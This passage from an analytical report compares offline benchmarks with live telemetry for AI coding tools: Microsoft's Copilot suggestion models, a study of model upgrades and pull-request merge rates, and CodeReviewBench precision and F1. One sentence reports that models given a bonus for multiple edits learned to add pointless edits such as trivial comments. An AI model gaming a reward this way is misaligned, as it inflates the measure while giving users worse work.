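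The LLM judge used in training, which had 14 quality criteria to apply, also often failed to flag misplaced lines, even after Microsoft added examples of the problem to the training data. The team then added a second judge that checked only for this fault, and created the 19-case check to detect the fault if it came back. *Worth Accepting* reports that JetBrains' Mellum team similarly missed a mistake in how requests reached the model until it ran the evaluation through the real product.

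At the start of the second phase, Microsoft tried the 2-in-1 model without the separate completion model. The model had correctly filled 92.0% of single-line gaps and 75.9% of longer ones on Augmented HumanEval, but with users, accepted suggestions fell by 22.5% and 30-second retained characters by 19.0%. The team suspected that many suggestions were too short or incomplete, such as a function's first line without its body. A test that removes only one line can't detect a missing function body.

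Microsoft responded by training the model to make longer, more complete suggestions. The average insertion grew from 38 to 59 characters on an offline benchmark, but five later candidates still had significantly fewer retained characters after five minutes. In the first phase, the team had given models a bonus for proposing several edits at once, and some learned to add pointless edits such as trivial comments.

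### Separating the model from the editor

Telemetry measures the whole product, including the client. Microsoft tested the final 3-in-1 model twice against the 2-in-1 model paired with the completion model, first on its own and then with four changes to the client.

| Change per user | New model alone | New model and client |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted suggestions | +2.9% | +4.4% |
| Dismissed suggestions | +12.2% | −10.1% |
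| Retained characters, 30 seconds | −13.3% | −3.3% |
| Retained characters, 5 minutes | −11.6% | −2.4% |
| Time until a suggestion appears | −10.8% | −11.0% |

On its own, the new model was faster, but users kept less of its code. With the client changes, the loss of retained characters was no longer significant, though it could still have been as large as 8.9% at 30 seconds. Dismissals rose with the new model alone but fell with the client changes. Since each experiment reports 12 measures, a strict correction for chance findings requires a p-value below 0.0042. The losses of retained characters in the first column meet that standard, but neither change in dismissals does.

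Changing one client setting affected dismissals more than the whole upgrade did. Previously, an ignored suggestion could reappear in a different visual form after the cursor moved. When Microsoft prevented this without changing the model, dismissals fell by 22.4%, with no significant change in accepted suggestions or retained characters.

This test and the final comparison used the same group of users with the complete new system, so their results can be combined. That group had 0.899 times as many dismissals as users of the old system and 0.776 times as many as users of the new system without the setting. Dividing 0.899 by 0.776 gives 1.16, so without the setting, the new system would have had about 16% more dismissals than the old one instead of 10% fewer. The 16% is rough because both inputs are uncertain, but it is close to the 12.2% rise for the model alone.

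Other client changes affected acceptance. When Microsoft stopped displaying suggestions piece by piece as they arrived, users accepted 10.2% fewer suggestions from the same model. Differences in telemetry between two coding tools may therefore reflect their interfaces more than their models.

### Two different baselines

The final model's offline scores look better than its live results, but the two comparisons have different baselines. Offline, Microsoft compared the 3-in-1 model with the 2-in-1 model alone. Accuracy rose from 92.0% to 93.7% on single lines, from 75.9% to 82.3% on longer gaps and from 84.2% to 88.0% on random stretches. Online, Microsoft compared it with the 2-in-1 model and the completion model together, which is a stronger baseline for this kind of task.

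The model improved on its direct predecessor but, on its own, did worse than the pair it was meant to replace. The 13.3% drop in code kept therefore doesn't show that users kept less code from a model that had become better at completion.

The change in grey inline text depended on the baseline. In the offline comparison, its share of the model's suggestions rose from 47% to 73%. In the live comparison, users of the new model and client saw 12.2% less of it, because the old completion model produced only grey inline text.

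Microsoft never compared the final system directly with the original three models. The experiments in the two phases involved different users, periods and baselines, so multiplying their results would not give the project's total effect.

### A survey of 25 users

Microsoft also surveyed about 200 of the most active users in an internal experiment, asking how the 3-in-1 model's suggestions compared with those of earlier weeks. Of the 25 who replied, 22 noticed no difference, three thought quality had improved and none thought it had declined. With so few replies, the true share who saw a decline could be as high as 11%. The respondents knew they were in an experiment, and Microsoft didn't survey a comparison group.

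The written comments are more informative. Six of the 16 people who wrote one complained that suggestions interfered with their work, for example by capturing the Tab or Enter key. If a developer presses Tab to indent a line just as a suggestion appears, telemetry can record an acceptance the developer didn't intend. If the developer undoes the insertion in time, it doesn't count toward retained characters, but it still counts toward the acceptance rate. Another developer complained about suggestions that restored just-deleted text.

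### Benchmark gains and merge rates

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026), a study from outside Microsoft, looked for a link between test scores and merged pull requests. In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Hua followed 297 of them on GitHub and compared them with 8,908 developers who had never used Fable 5.

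Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by only 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to 4.3). Five ordinary model upgrades changed it by −0.9 points (−1.9 to 0.2). In six upgrades with published scores, the new model scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro than the old one.

The merge rate could have risen by at most 5.5 points, because before the upgrades developers already merged 94.5% of their pull requests within a week. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% of merges were by the developer who opened the pull request, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. These merges are very different from the decisions of METR's maintainers. Hua also estimated that developers who upgraded merged 2.4% more pull requests a week, but the interval runs from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more. The paper's title is too strong, because the data are consistent with a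 useful gain in output and don't measure whether the code was better.

### Precision and F1 in CodeReviewBench

Fixed tests and live data can agree on one property of a tool and disagree on another. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *CODEREVIEWBENCH*, studied AI tools that comment on pull requests. Their live benchmark covers more than 500,000 pull requests on GitHub, where an LLM judge decides whether developers acted on each suggestion. Their fixed set has 50 pull requests and a list of 136 issues that experts consider worth raising. They used three measures:

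- Precision is the share of a tool's suggestions that were useful. In live use, this means that the developer acted on them. On the fixed set, it means that they match an issue on the experts' list.
- Recall is the share of the relevant issues that the tool raised. These are the issues that developers fixed after the review or, on the fixed set, those on the experts' list.
- F1 combines the two in one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is closer to the lower of them.

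In live use, the tool Greptile had a precision of 72.8% and a recall of 37.4%, for an F1 of 49.4%. CodeRabbit, which comments more freely, had lower precision (55.4%) but higher recall (49.9%), for a higher F1 of 52.5%.

Across the 11 tools in both benchmarks, the rank correlation between live and fixed-set results was 0.69 for precision (95% interval 0.12 to 0.94). It was 0.53 for recall (not significant) and −0.05 for F1.

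F1 shows no agreement, even though precision and recall each show some, because the balance between them differs between live use and the fixed set. A small gain in recall changes F1 by (precision / recall)² times as much as an equal gain in precision. In live use, precision is on average 1.53 times recall, because developers fix only some of the issues they could, so recall counts about 2.3 times as much as precision. On the fixed set the ratio is 0.78, so recall counts only about 0.6 times as much. F1 therefore mainly rewards thorough tools in live use and selective tools on the fixed set.

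Precision is the safer measure to carry over from a fixed test set to live use, although 11 tools are too few to rank close competitors reliably. Precision also seems to reflect real quality. Experts who assessed 150 comments without knowing what the developers had done found more real issues in comments from tools with higher live precision (rank correlation 0.69). Two of the researchers work for companies with tools in the ranking, Greptile and Augment.

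The two benchmarks can also be checked against each other over time. Zhang and colleagues found eight sudden changes in tools' live F1 scores, five of which matched updates the vendors had announced. They had fixed-set results from before and after five of the eight changes, and each time the fixed-set score had moved in the same direction as the live score. So F1 may still be useful for following one tool, even though it can't be relied on to rank tools in the same order on both benchmarks.

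For legacy code, live precision misses warnings that prove correct only after the merge. Suppose a review tool warns that the copied invoice routine changes the rounding, but the developer thinks the new rounding is correct and merges the patch anyway. The warning is counted as useless even if the monthly report later fails, because the benchmark doesn't count fixes made in later pull requests.

### Five minutes of retention

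Copilot's telemetry covers a much shorter period, since it stops checking accepted code after five minutes. A developer can notice an unwanted line in that time, but the telemetry doesn't measure whether the next person will understand the code or be able to change it safely.

Longer experiments would not solve this, because Microsoft assigns individual users to each version and averages the results per user. In an old system, a bad suggestion often creates extra work for a colleague, who may have the other version of Copilot or not use it at all. That work would then count against the wrong version or go unrecorded. To measure the effect on maintenance, a company would have to assign whole teams or codebases to each version and follow the code through later changes.
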